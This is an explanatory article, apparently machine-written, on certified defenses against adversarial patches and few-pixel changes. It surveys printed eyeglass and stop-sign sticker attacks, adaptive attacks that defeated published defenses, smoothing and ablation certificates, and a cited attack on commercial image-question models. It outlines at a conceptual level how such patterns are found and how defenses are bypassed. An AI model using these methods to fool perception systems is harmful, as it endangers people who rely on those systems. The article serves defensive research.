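# Certified defenses against adversarial patches and few-pixel changes, and how well they model physical attacks

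## Stickers, perturbation sets and certificates

An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture a label such as "stop sign" or "banana") give a wrong label. The attacker can set pixels inside the region to any value but can't change any outside it. The physical version of such a patch is a printed sticker. A certified defense against patches is a classifier together with a procedure that proves, for a given image, that no patch of a stated size could change the label. Related defenses prove that an attacker could not change the label by altering a few pixels scattered anywhere in the image.

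Patches are one kind of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model err. The better-known kind is a faint change spread over the whole picture, often too small for a person to notice. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) separates digital attacks, which edit pixels after the camera has produced the image, from physical attacks, which alter the object or interfere with the camera's view of it. Faint changes suit digital attacks much better than physical ones, because they tend to be lost when the image is printed and photographed.

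### Three printed attacks

Printing can erase small digital changes. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues made a face-recognition network misidentify every face they tried in digital photographs by changing each facial pixel by an average of 1.7 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Printing a change and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times as large as those changes.

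So they allowed conspicuous changes, but only to the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the image. They found a pattern for the frames by gradient descent, repeatedly computing how the network's output responds to a small change in each pixel and adjusting the pixels in the direction that helps the attacker. They penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, and they optimised a single pattern to work across many photographs of the wearer. A frame cost about $0.22 to print. Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, and the networks misidentified them in at least 80% of the photographs, though against one network one of the three needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to reach that rate. Passing as a particular other person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on who was imitating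 whom. The wearers stood indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) looked for a single pattern that would fool a classifier as a driver approached a road sign. They photographed signs from various distances and angles, added synthetic changes of brightness and cropping, and searched for a pattern that worked on average over all the images. They confined it to a mask that resembled graffiti, on the theory that people often see graffiti on signs and ignore it. When they put the pattern on a real stop sign as black and white stickers, the classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all the stationary test images, taken from 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot from a moving car.

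The researchers had trained that classifier themselves, on 17 kinds of American sign, and they cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With partly random crops, the success rate for the intended wrong label fell to about 70%. This is good evidence that stickers can make a classifier mislabel a sign under changing views, but much weaker evidence that they would work against a production vehicle. The later attack in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) does not need stickers designed for one sign, because the same plain stickers in the same place cause errors on many different street signs. However, the tests used Street View images and no physical stickers.

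Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had already removed the dependence on the object. They trained one patch to maximise the average log-probability of a chosen label over random images and random positions, rotations and scalings of the patch. They then printed it and laid it on a table near a banana. A standard network that had reported "banana" with 97% confidence now reported "toaster" with 99%. Their explanation is that a classifier that must give a single label learns to pick out the most salient item in view, and that the patch is far more salient to the network than real objects are. Pasting in a picture of an actual toaster worked much less well. The printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone app that they had not used in training, but only when it filled a significant part of the image.

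None of these attackers tries to make the change invisible. The glasses pass for ordinary eyewear and the stickers for vandalism. Brown and colleagues also point out that many systems run without a human checking each input.

### Defenses that only known attacks had tested

For years, defenses that were designed and tested against known attacks often failed against new ones. Defensive distillation, for example, which retrains a network on the probabilities that a first copy of it produced, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then designed new attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation.

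They had built something close to what researchers now call an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why many defenses look strong until they face such an attack. Most attacks follow the gradient, as the search for the eyeglass pattern did. If a defense adds a step with no usable gradient, the search stalls and the defense looks robust, even though the harmful images still exist. Athalye and colleagues ran such defenses unchanged in the forward direction but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, which was often enough to restart the search. Of nine defenses from one 2018 conference, seven relied on unusable gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

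In response, defenders began to run adaptive attacks on their own work, but this helped less than hoped. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defenses that had already been tested this way. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so a defender cannot rely on one standard adaptive attack.

Patch defenses have also failed against attackers who account for them. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested two on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Local Gradient Smoothing dims regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. Against a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, accuracy was 78% when the attacker ignored the defense and 14% when the attacker included the smoothing step in the gradient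 computation. Digital Watermarking masks regions where the network's error is unusually sensitive to the pixels, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 13% when the attacker accounted for it. In these tests, the attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image.

More recent results mostly follow the pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven patch defenses for systems that locate and name objects. Adaptive attacks could still bypass existing defenses to a substantial degree, although defenses with complex or random components held up relatively well. *IAP* (2025) introduced a patch attack that succeeded every time against a defense called SAC, while the best earlier attack in the comparison succeeded 11.6% of the time. Tests using only those earlier attacks would have suggested that SAC nearly solved the problem.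 Faint digital changes also remain a threat. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used a technique from 2016 to mislead commercial models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to refute a defense, while the defender has to show that every attack fails. A proof can show this, but testing cannot.

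### What a certificate quantifies over

A proof about "every attack" needs a definition of what the attacker may do. For an image x, the perturbation set A(x) is the set of all altered images that the attacker is allowed to produce. If y is the correct label, a certificate for x is a proof that the defended classifier D satisfies

D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

In the 2023 survey *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues distinguish certified defenses from heuristic ones solely by the words "for every", meaning that a certificate must hold for every altered image in A(x). The attacker may know the defense, the network's weights and the proof itself, but that knowledge doesn't help as long as the altered image lies in A(x).

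Four perturbation sets matter for stickers. In all four, the pixel values of every altered image must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness).

- **L-infinity ball:** all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. Every pixel may change, but none by more than ε.
- **L2 ball:** all x′ with √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε. The bound applies to the Euclidean length of the total change, so the attacker can spread it out or concentrate it.
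- **L0 ball:** all x′ that differ from x in at most k pixels, anywhere and by any amount. A colour pixel has three values, but following Carlini and Wagner it counts once however many of the three change.
- **Patch set:** all images r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′, where x′ is any image at all and r is a grid that is 0 inside the patch and 1 outside it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

The last formula comes from *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). The grid r is 1 where the original pixel is kept and 0 where the attacker's pixel replaces it. The replaced pixels can form any region on an allowed list, which most often contains every position of one square of fixed size.

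A grey image of 4 by 4 pixels, all at 0.5, is enough to show how much these sets differ. Here is one member of each, with bounds of 0.1 for L-infinity, 0.4 for L2, four pixels for L0, and a patch of 2 by 2:

```
L-infinity           L2                   L0                   patch

0.6 0.4 0.6 0.4      0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5      1.0 0.5 0.5 0.0      0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5
0.4 0.6 0.4 0.6      0.5 0.9 0.5 0.5      0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5      0.5 1.0 0.0 0.5
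0.6 0.4 0.6 0.4      0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5      0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5      0.5 0.0 1.0 0.5
0.4 0.6 0.4 0.6      0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5      0.0 0.5 0.5 1.0      0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5
```

Under the L-infinity bound, the attacker can lay a faint checkerboard over the whole image but cannot blacken any pixel. Under the L2 bound, the attacker can use the whole budget on one pixel, as shown here, or change four pixels by 0.2 each or all sixteen by 0.1 each. The checkerboard on the left is therefore in this set too. Blackening a pixel would still exceed the limit, because it takes a change of 0.5. The L0 attacker can blacken or whiten any four pixels, such as those in the corners. The patch attacker can do the same, but only to four pixels that form a square.

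A 2 by 2 patch fits into a 4 by 4 image in 9 positions, while there are 1,820 ways to choose four of the image's sixteen pixels. The 1,820 choices include the 9 patch positions, so the patch set lies inside the L0 ball of radius four. A certificate for the L0 ball therefore also covers the patch, but a patch certificate does not cover the whole ball. To certify the L0 ball, the defender has to prove robustness over a much larger set.

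Enlarging an L-infinity ball until it contains the patch has a more basic problem. On a mid-grey image, ε must reach 0.5 to allow even one black pixel, and the ball then contains every possible image. A classifier certified on that ball would have to give every image the same label. An L2 ball of radius 1 contains every 2 by 2 patch on this image without containing every image, but it also includes changes of 0.25 to all sixteen pixels. Only experiments can show whether networks made robust within L-infinity or L2 balls also resist real stickers.

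The mismatch arose because researchers adopted these distances as rough stand-ins for what a person would fail to notice, and Carlini and Wagner already said that none of them measures human perception perfectly. A patch set instead describes which part of the scene the attacker can reach.

Certified defenses have to cover all possible patched images at once, because even the toy patch set is too large to check image by image. With 256 grey levels, four free pixels in 9 positions give about 39 billion combinations. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a square patch with 2% of the area has more than 37,000 positions and over a thousand free pixels in each.

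### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

Two numbers summarise the performance of a certified defense on a set of test images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the defended model labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and that also have a certificate for the stated perturbation set. The attacker may change nothing, so A(x) always includes x itself, and a certificate implies a correct answer on the unaltered image. Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

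Xiang and colleagues report that PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels anywhere in the image. The model classifies another 21.8% of the images correctly but without a certificate. A successful patch may exist for some of these, and for others the proof method may be too weak to show that none exists.

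Chiang and colleagues note that accuracy against the worst allowed attack is generally intractable to compute, but that it lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy under any particular attack, since a better attack might do more damage. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports both bounds for German road signs and a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Its best model has 93.7% clean accuracy, 85.7% accuracy under a patch attack, and 60.0% certified accuracy. The model's worst-case accuracy on those test images is therefore between 60.0% and 85.7%, and probably well below 85.7%, because the attack targeted the undefended network and placed each patch at random.

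That floor holds only for the stated perturbation set. Each certificate concerns one image and one such set, so a proof for a single patch covering 2.4% of the image does not establish what a 3% patch or two small patches would do. Zheng and colleagues name this dependence on a predefined size and number of patches as the main limitation of certified defenses. However, an attacker who controls a square may leave some of its pixels unchanged, so a certificate for the square also covers a patch of any other shape that fits inside it, as Chiang and colleagues note.

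Certified accuracy can also be measured only on labelled test images, because the check compares the model's answers with the true label. Images from a camera on the road have no such label and may already contain a patch. Xiang and colleagues present PatchCleanser's certified accuracy as an estimate of robustness in deployment, and explicitly do not promise a correct answer on any individual image there.

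## Do real stickers fit inside norm balls?

A sticker of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers. It contains 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If the attacker changes each value by 0.5, half the range from black to full brightness, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.5, about sixteen times a common bound of 8/255. Its L2 norm is √(3,072 × 0.5²), or about 27.7.

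Half the brightness range is a modest assumption, because a patch attacker may set any value to 0 or 1, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more away from the original. So for every photograph, some allowed patch is at least 27.7 away, and an L2 ball with a smaller radius cannot contain the patch set. For a completely black photograph, the radius must be at least 55.4.

The same arithmetic gives the sizes of some other changes:

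| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | L-infinity size | L2 size | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| A 32 by 32 sticker, every value moved by 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 | 1,024 |
| Eyeglass frames on 6.5% of the image, every value moved by 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 3,261 |
| The whole image, every value moved by 8/255 | 0.03 | 12.2 | 50,176 |

The faint change in the last row just fits inside the common L-infinity ball. But it alters every pixel, so it lies outside the patch set and every L0 ball with a radius below 50,176 pixels. A patch certificate therefore gives no protection against faint changes to the whole image, and an L-infinity certificate at 8/255 gives none against a sticker with noticeable contrast.

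### How far L2 certificates reach

A defender could in principle certify an L2 ball large enough to contain the sticker, but today's certifiable radii are much too small.

The largest come from randomized smoothing. The defense adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks a base classifier to label many such noisy copies, and answers with the most common label. If the attacker shifts the image a short distance compared with σ, the cloud of noisy copies moves only slightly, and the vote shares can change only by a limited amount. If the winning label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the answer stays the same for every change of L2 size up to

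R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses an image-generating model to clean each noisy copy before classifying it, and trains the classifier on the copies that the cleaning distorted most. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the method's certified accuracy was 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at radius 1 and 29% at radius 3. Each certificate is statistical, with a 0.1% chance of error.

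The formula shows why the radii stop there. Hedayatnia and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies per image. Even if the classifier gives the same answer on all 10,000, we can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.9993, which limits R to about 3.2σ. Their largest σ on ImageNet was 1, which is the whole range from black to full brightness. To certify a radius of 27.7, they would need a σ of almost 9. Drawing a billion copies per image would lower that only to about 5, and probably no classifier could recognise an object through such noise. A better formula probably wouldn't close the gap either, since *Position* (2025), which lists several ways to derive a smoothing radius, rates this type of worst-case analysis as the best performing.

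Certificates without statistical uncertainty cover smaller perturbations. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) built networks whose output cannot change faster than the image does, so the top label's lead over the others gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change. Its two-billion-parameter models reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 41.2% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4% at radius 1.

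Turning a single black pixel white exceeds a radius of 1. A radius of 3 covers three such changes, or twelve pixels whose values all change by 0.5. A 32 by 32 sticker fits within that radius only if its values typically change by no more than 0.054, or 14 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. This change is smaller than the printing error that Sharif and colleagues measured, so an attacker could hardly print a sticker that faint.

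### Patches inside the L0 ball

A sticker's contrast doesn't affect whether it fits inside an L0 ball, which limits only the number of changed pixels. As in the 4 by 4 example, the ball contains every patch if its limit equals the patch's area, which is 1,024 pixels for a 32 by 32 sticker. With a limit of 1,023, it would miss the patches that change all of their pixels.

The gap between the two sets is far wider at this size. The square can sit in 193 positions across and 193 down, or 37,249 in all, while there are about 10^2169 ways to choose any 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels. A computer can check the 37,249 positions one by one, but no computer could check every pixel subset, so a proof for the L0 ball has to treat them all together. An L0 certificate used against a patch therefore also has to cover a vast number of scattered patterns that no single sticker could produce.

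Certifying against few-pixel changes would be worthwhile if something in the physical world produced them. The obvious candidate is a faulty camera sensor, but its effect on the image may be faint. A camera with 12 million sensor elements has about 240 of them for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image. If the software shrinks the photograph by averaging, one dead element changes one pixel by at most 1/240 of the full range, or about one step on the scale from 0 to 255. An L-infinity ball describes changes that small. Software that keeps one element in 240 and discards the others would let some faults through at full strength, but the attacker still wouldn't choose where the sensor fails.

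Dirt on the lens doesn't fit well either. A speck or raindrop on the glass is far out of focus, so it dims or distorts a whole region of neighbouring pixels. A drop is closer to a blurred, half-transparent patch than to a few isolated pixels. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists one attack that imitates weather on a camera lens and another that imitates raindrops.

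An attacker who wants to change individual pixels therefore needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as hacking into the camera system. An attacker with that much access has little reason to change only a few pixels.

L0 is easier to justify for thin or scattered objects. A scratch two pixels wide across the full width of the image changes 448 pixels, less than 1% of the total, which is well inside the L0 ball of 1,024. The smallest square that contains the scratch is the entire image, so no useful certificate for a square patch covers it. The stop-sign attack of Eykholt and colleagues raises the same difficulty because it used several separate small rectangles. With an L0 certificate, the defender needs to know only the total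 area of the pieces, not their shape, number or arrangement.

Thin marks can make a classifier fail. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) drew lines at random angles across handwritten digits and tested them on a classifier that had withstood every published L-infinity attack. Half the time they found an error within six tries, without any knowledge of the network. This was a digital test on very small images, but a wire or a crack in front of a camera would look much the same.

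So the L0 ball is a reasonable way to cover irregularly shaped physical changes, but it describes any one of them poorly, because neighbouring points on a real object usually change together. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, compare L0 with their own attack model, a single rectangle, and argue that requiring the changed pixels to be contiguous reflects a common physical limitation.

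### Norm-trained classifiers against glasses and stickers

The arithmetic shows that stickers lie outside the usual balls, but a network made robust inside a ball could still become robust outside it as a side effect. Wu and colleagues tested this with the eyeglass frames and the stop-sign stickers. In both tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the network and succeeded by causing any wrong label.

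They compared two ways of making a network robust. The first was adversarial training against L-infinity changes, in which they repeatedly attacked the current network and taught it the correct label for the attacked images. Each attack took several gradient steps and pulled the image back into the ball whenever a step left it. They used bounds of 4 and 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Training directly at 16 made no progress, so they also tried starting at 4 and doubling the bound in stages up to 32. The second method was randomized smoothing, with σ from 0.25 to 1 and 1,000 noisy copies per image.

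In the glasses test, the classifier distinguished ten people in 224 by 224 pixel photographs and labelled 98.9% of the unaltered test images correctly. The most robust version of adversarial training was less than 40% accurate against strong attacks and less than 70% accurate on unaltered faces. The gradual version kept much more of its accuracy on unaltered faces but was far less robust. Smoothing was even less robust, with accuracy below 20% under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

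The results on stop signs were less bleak. An undefended classifier read all 40 test signs correctly without stickers and 25% of them under the strongest sticker attack. The best L-infinity training raised accuracy under that attack to 42.5%, and the best smoothing raised it to 62.5%. Each sign counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the gain from L-infinity training is seven signs.

Smoothing may have done better here because the images were smaller. The sign images were 32 by 32 pixels. A 7 by 7 sticker that changes every value it covers by 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 6, while the frames on the larger face images reach about 49. The stickers were therefore much closer to the distances at which smoothing has some effect. Wu and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits their numbers.

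Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor results. Resisting changes within a norm ball might be so hard that the networks never learned to do it, or they might have learned it but the ball was the wrong set of changes to defend against. To test this, they attacked the same kinds of network with the changes that each defense was meant to resist. Under an L-infinity attack of size 8 on all the face images, the undefended network scored 0%, and a network from gradual training up to size 16 scored 73.6%. Under an L2 attack of size 3, the undefended network scored 3.2%, and smoothing with σ = 1 scored 83.0%. The face networks had therefore learned to resist changes within a norm ball, but this resistance didn't carry over to glasses.

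This is good evidence for a mismatch, but it doesn't show whether the shape of the set or its size is responsible. An L2 attack of size 3 is far weaker than glasses frames that can change the image by an L2 distance of 49. Perhaps a network that resisted L2 changes of size 49 would resist the glasses too. Nobody knows how to train one, and attempts to enlarge the L-infinity ball went badly. When trained with a bound of 32, the traffic-sign networks misread more than 90% of the unaltered stop signs.

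### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues then changed the set of allowed perturbations. In their rectangular occlusion attack, the attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with a harmful pattern. The rectangle models only two features of the glasses and the stop-sign stickers. Both cover part of the view, and the covered part has to be small if the attacker wants to avoid suspicion.

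Finding the worst pattern at every position would take too long to repeat throughout training. They split the search into two steps:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image, in steps of five pixels for faces and two for signs, and keep the position where it raises the network's error most.
2. Run the gradient attack inside the rectangle at that position, changing each value by up to half the brightness range.

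A faster variant estimates how sensitive the network is to each possible rectangle by adding up the squared gradients inside it. It tries the grey rectangle only at the most sensitive positions, 30 for faces and 10 for signs. Both variants then train the network on the attacked images. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face image and 5% of a sign.

The table compares results for stop-sign stickers and for square face patches modelled on the patch of Brown and colleagues. For the two norm-based methods, it shows the best result from any setting Wu and colleagues tried.

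| Training method | Stop signs, strongest sticker attack | Faces, patch on 10% of the image | Faces, patch on 20% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 42.5% | 53.6% | 28.9% |
| Randomized smoothing | 62.5% | 58.8% | 26.6% |
| Rectangles, full search | 90.5% | 97.8% | 81.2% |

The rectangle-trained networks also did much better against the eyeglass frames than the best norm-based ones, even though frames are not rectangles. Two rectangle shapes of similar area gave similar results on the glasses, as long as the attack inside the rectangle ran for enough steps. On stop signs, a 7 by 7 square did clearly better than a 10 by 5 rectangle.

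Training against L-infinity perturbations, the wrong set for patches, made face-recognition networks easier to fool with small patches. When the patch covered 5% of the image, the undefended network scored 80.7%, while the L-infinity-trained networks scored 57.4% at best. On traffic signs, however, the best L-infinity training helped at every patch size.

Rectangle training lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic signs of all kinds from 98.7% to 92.5% with the full search, or to 95.8% with the faster one. On faces, the network trained on 100 by 50 rectangles still resisted patches with twice that area, but its accuracy fell to 24.2% when patches covered 25% of the image.

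All of these attacks were simulated on digital images. Wu and colleagues pasted frames and stickers into photographs and ignored the problems of printing and changing viewpoints. They argue that this makes the test harder for the defense, because a real attacker would also have to solve those problems, so they treat their results as a lower bound on robustness to physical attacks. That seems right about the limits on the attacker, but distance, glare and odd angles also make an unaltered sign harder to read, so accuracy on the road could still be lower than in the simulation.

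Wu and colleagues' rectangle training also comes without a proof of robustness, so a stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed. They ended by asking whether anyone could certify robustness to their rectangles. Later defenses certify robustness to the patch set, and training on covered images matters for them too. Saxena and colleagues report that PatchCleanser fails on traffic signs without it.

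### Later tests on person detectors

Two more recent papers tested L-infinity training as a defense against patches and adversarial clothing, on networks that locate people in images. They report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the network misses people or detects people who aren't there.

Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that other researchers had trained against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. It scored 96.0 on unaltered images and between 93 and 95 under two attacks that make faint changes to the whole image. Its score fell to 55.5 under an attack that pastes a patch onto each person, and to 9.6 under one that simulates a larger patch on a T-shirt. Wu and colleagues had found much the same pattern for faces, with an older network and a different task.

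*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results. It compared ordinary and L-infinity-trained versions of three detectors under the same pasted-patch attack. L-infinity training raised the score from 37.3 to 56.1 on one detector and from 2.4 to 23.5 on another, but lowered it from 53.9 to 29.9 on the third. The effect outside the ball seems to depend on the network, and a defender could not have predicted its direction from the perturbation sets alone. The two papers share four authors and one of the trained detectors, so they aren't independent replications.

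Surprisingly, when Li and colleagues trained a detector on patches alone, it scored 35.4 under the patch attack, slightly below the undefended detector. The score rose to 72.8 when they added faint L-infinity changes over the whole image during training, and to 77.6 when they also split each training patch into small blocks and altered only the half to which the network was most sensitive. This seems to conflict with the success of rectangle training, but the two experiments differ in several ways. For example, Li and colleagues limited their training patches to changes of 64/255, which covers much less than the full patch set.

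One of their comparisons is relevant to the L0 ball. They shrank the blocks to single pixels, so that the training changes became scattered dots within the patch, and this worked less well than training on blocks in two of three cases. The score fell by about ten points under the patch attack and from 60.2 to 20.4 against one kind of adversarial clothing, but it rose slightly, from 56.4 to 59.4, against a camouflage design.

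Zhang and colleagues give a plausible reason why the two kinds of robustness might work well together, which is that L-infinity training handles the faint patches that their blurring defense misses. The defense blurs regions with unusually strong local contrast, so an attacker who knows this can use a low-contrast patch. One such patch cut the score of an otherwise ordinary detector with this defense to 58.8. When they used an L-infinity-trained detector with the same blurring step, the score never fell below 88.0 in the three adaptive attacks they tried.

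They also prove that a faint change has low local contrast, but this supports the division of labour in only one direction, because a change with low local contrast need not be faint. A plain white square can alter every pixel it covers by a large amount and have no contrast except at its edges. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* found that plain stickers can fool sign classifiers, so this gap may matter.

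Both groups also ran their detectors on existing videos of people wearing adversarial clothes. Li and colleagues report that their detector found the wearers in most frames, while an undefended one often missed them. The footage is real, but the clothes were not designed to fool the new defenses.

### Why would an attacker keep the change small?

In 2018, before any of these tests, Gilmer and colleagues questioned the security case for norm balls. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defenses and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may add any change whose norm stays below a bound. Most of these papers presented their work as a contribution to security, so they looked for a real system whose attackers would face that restriction, but found none.

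Their examples show attackers with different limits. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because viewers won't mind. A banned person trying to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard can wear any disguise that looks like a real face. A spammer can build an image from scratch. None of these attackers needs an unnoticeable change, though one would help some of them by giving them deniability or more time before anyone reacts. If a faint change doesn't work, they can try a larger one.

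They argue that a norm would be the wrong measure even for an attacker who did have to stay unnoticed. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Two images at the same L2 distance from an original can also look very different from each other.

Gilmer and colleagues' stop-sign example is more damaging. Someone who wants a self-driving car to run a stop sign can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down works every time. Signs also fall over in storms, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. They add that a defense can lower security if it reduces accuracy on ordinary images, because an attacker can wait for or choose an unmodified image that the system already gets wrong.

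Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the total number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and transfer them to other models. A defender should therefore weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model became the better choice once attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow also defended small-norm work as basic research that might later help with security. He and two colleagues had proposed norm balls as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the solutions had not yet carried over.

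The best current reply comes from work on person detectors. L-infinity training alone is an unreliable defense against stickers, but in both papers it made a defense aimed at patches much stronger. That is a practical reason to study small changes even when the concern is large ones. Faint changes also suit attackers in some digital settings. Someone who publishes a doctored picture, knowing that others will ask a commercial AI model about it, has good reason to make it look untouched.

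Patch sets avoid only some of the criticism. They allow conspicuous changes, and they describe far better than a norm ball what a person with a printer and access to a sign can do. But a small patch set still excludes a bag over the sign or a change of lighting across the whole scene. Gilmer and colleagues noted that the stop-sign stickers might count as small in the L0 sense, but still thought the attack took a lot of work compared with putting a bag over the sign. A patch certificate is mainly relevant against an attacker who wants the sign to stay up and remain readable to people, so that nobody comes to fix it.

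## Certifying few-pixel changes by hiding most of the image

An attacker can choose 8 pixels from a 784-pixel image in about 3 × 10^18 ways, too many to check one by one. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) avoids this search by deciding the label with many votes, most of which cannot depend on the changed pixels.

Their method, randomized ablation, has four steps. Here d is the number of pixels in the image and k is the number that stay visible.

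1. Pick k of the d pixels at random and replace all the others with a special "no information" value. This replacement is the ablation.
2. Have a base classifier label the result. The base classifier is an ordinary network that has practised on images with most of their pixels missing.
3. Repeat this with thousands of new random choices.
4. Answer with the label that gets the most votes.

The 4 by 4 image from earlier is small enough to count every vote. If two pixels stay visible, there are 120 possible copies, one for each pair of pixels. If the attacker changes four pixels, the other twelve form 66 pairs, and the copies that show those pairs look the same before and after the attack. The attacker can influence only the other 54 votes. If the base classifier was right on 115 of the 120 copies, at least 61 correct votes remain, which is still a majority. This bound holds whichever four pixels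 the attacker changes and whatever values they take.

### The theorem and its proof

Let r be the largest number of pixels that the attacker may change, and let p be the share of all possible copies to which the base classifier gives a certain label. The theorem states that the attack can move p by at most

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

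The proof divides the possible copies into those that show at least one changed pixel and those that show none. A copy that shows none is identical for the original and the altered image, so the base classifier gives it the same label. Of the C(d, k) possible copies, C(d − r, k) show none of a given set of r pixels. The remaining copies make up a share Δ of the total, and only their votes can change. If the attacker changes fewer than r pixels, fewer votes can change.

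A label that starts with a share p of the votes therefore keeps at least p − Δ. If p − Δ > 0.5, the label still has a majority, and the defense gives the same answer for every image in the L0 ball of radius r. The proof holds for any base classifier because it assumes the attacker controls every vote in which a changed pixel is visible.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, so d is 784. They got their best certificates with about 45 visible pixels. With k = 45 and 8 changed pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so the winning label needs more than 88% of the votes. For 11 changed pixels, it needs about 98%. For 12, Δ exceeds 0.5, so even a unanimous vote is not enough.

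### Estimating the vote

There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, which is too many to count every vote. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 random copies to find the likely winner and another 10,000 to compute a lower bound on its share of the votes, p, that holds with 95% confidence. They used this bound in place of p.

An unlucky sample can make the share look larger than it is, so each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being based on a wrong bound. This doesn't mean that 5% of attacks succeed. A defender can reduce the uncertainty by drawing more copies. Repeating the MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence did not change the median certificates.

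The theorem applies to the label that wins the full vote, but the defense also has to estimate that winner from a sample. It abstains when the leading labels' votes are too close to identify the winner. With 45 visible pixels, this happened on 0.45% of the MNIST images.

The base classifier also has to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi stored each brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so white is (1, 0) and black is (0, 1). A missing pixel is (0, 0), which no real brightness produces. A colour pixel needs six numbers instead of three. The proof works with any fixed value for missing pixels, and the choice mattered little. Using the average grey of the training images lowered MNIST accuracy from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median certificate from 8 pixels to 7. Few real pixels have exactly that grey value, so the network can still distinguish them from missing ones.

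### How many pixels the certificates cover

The usual summary is the median certified radius, the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

| Test images | Visible pixels | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
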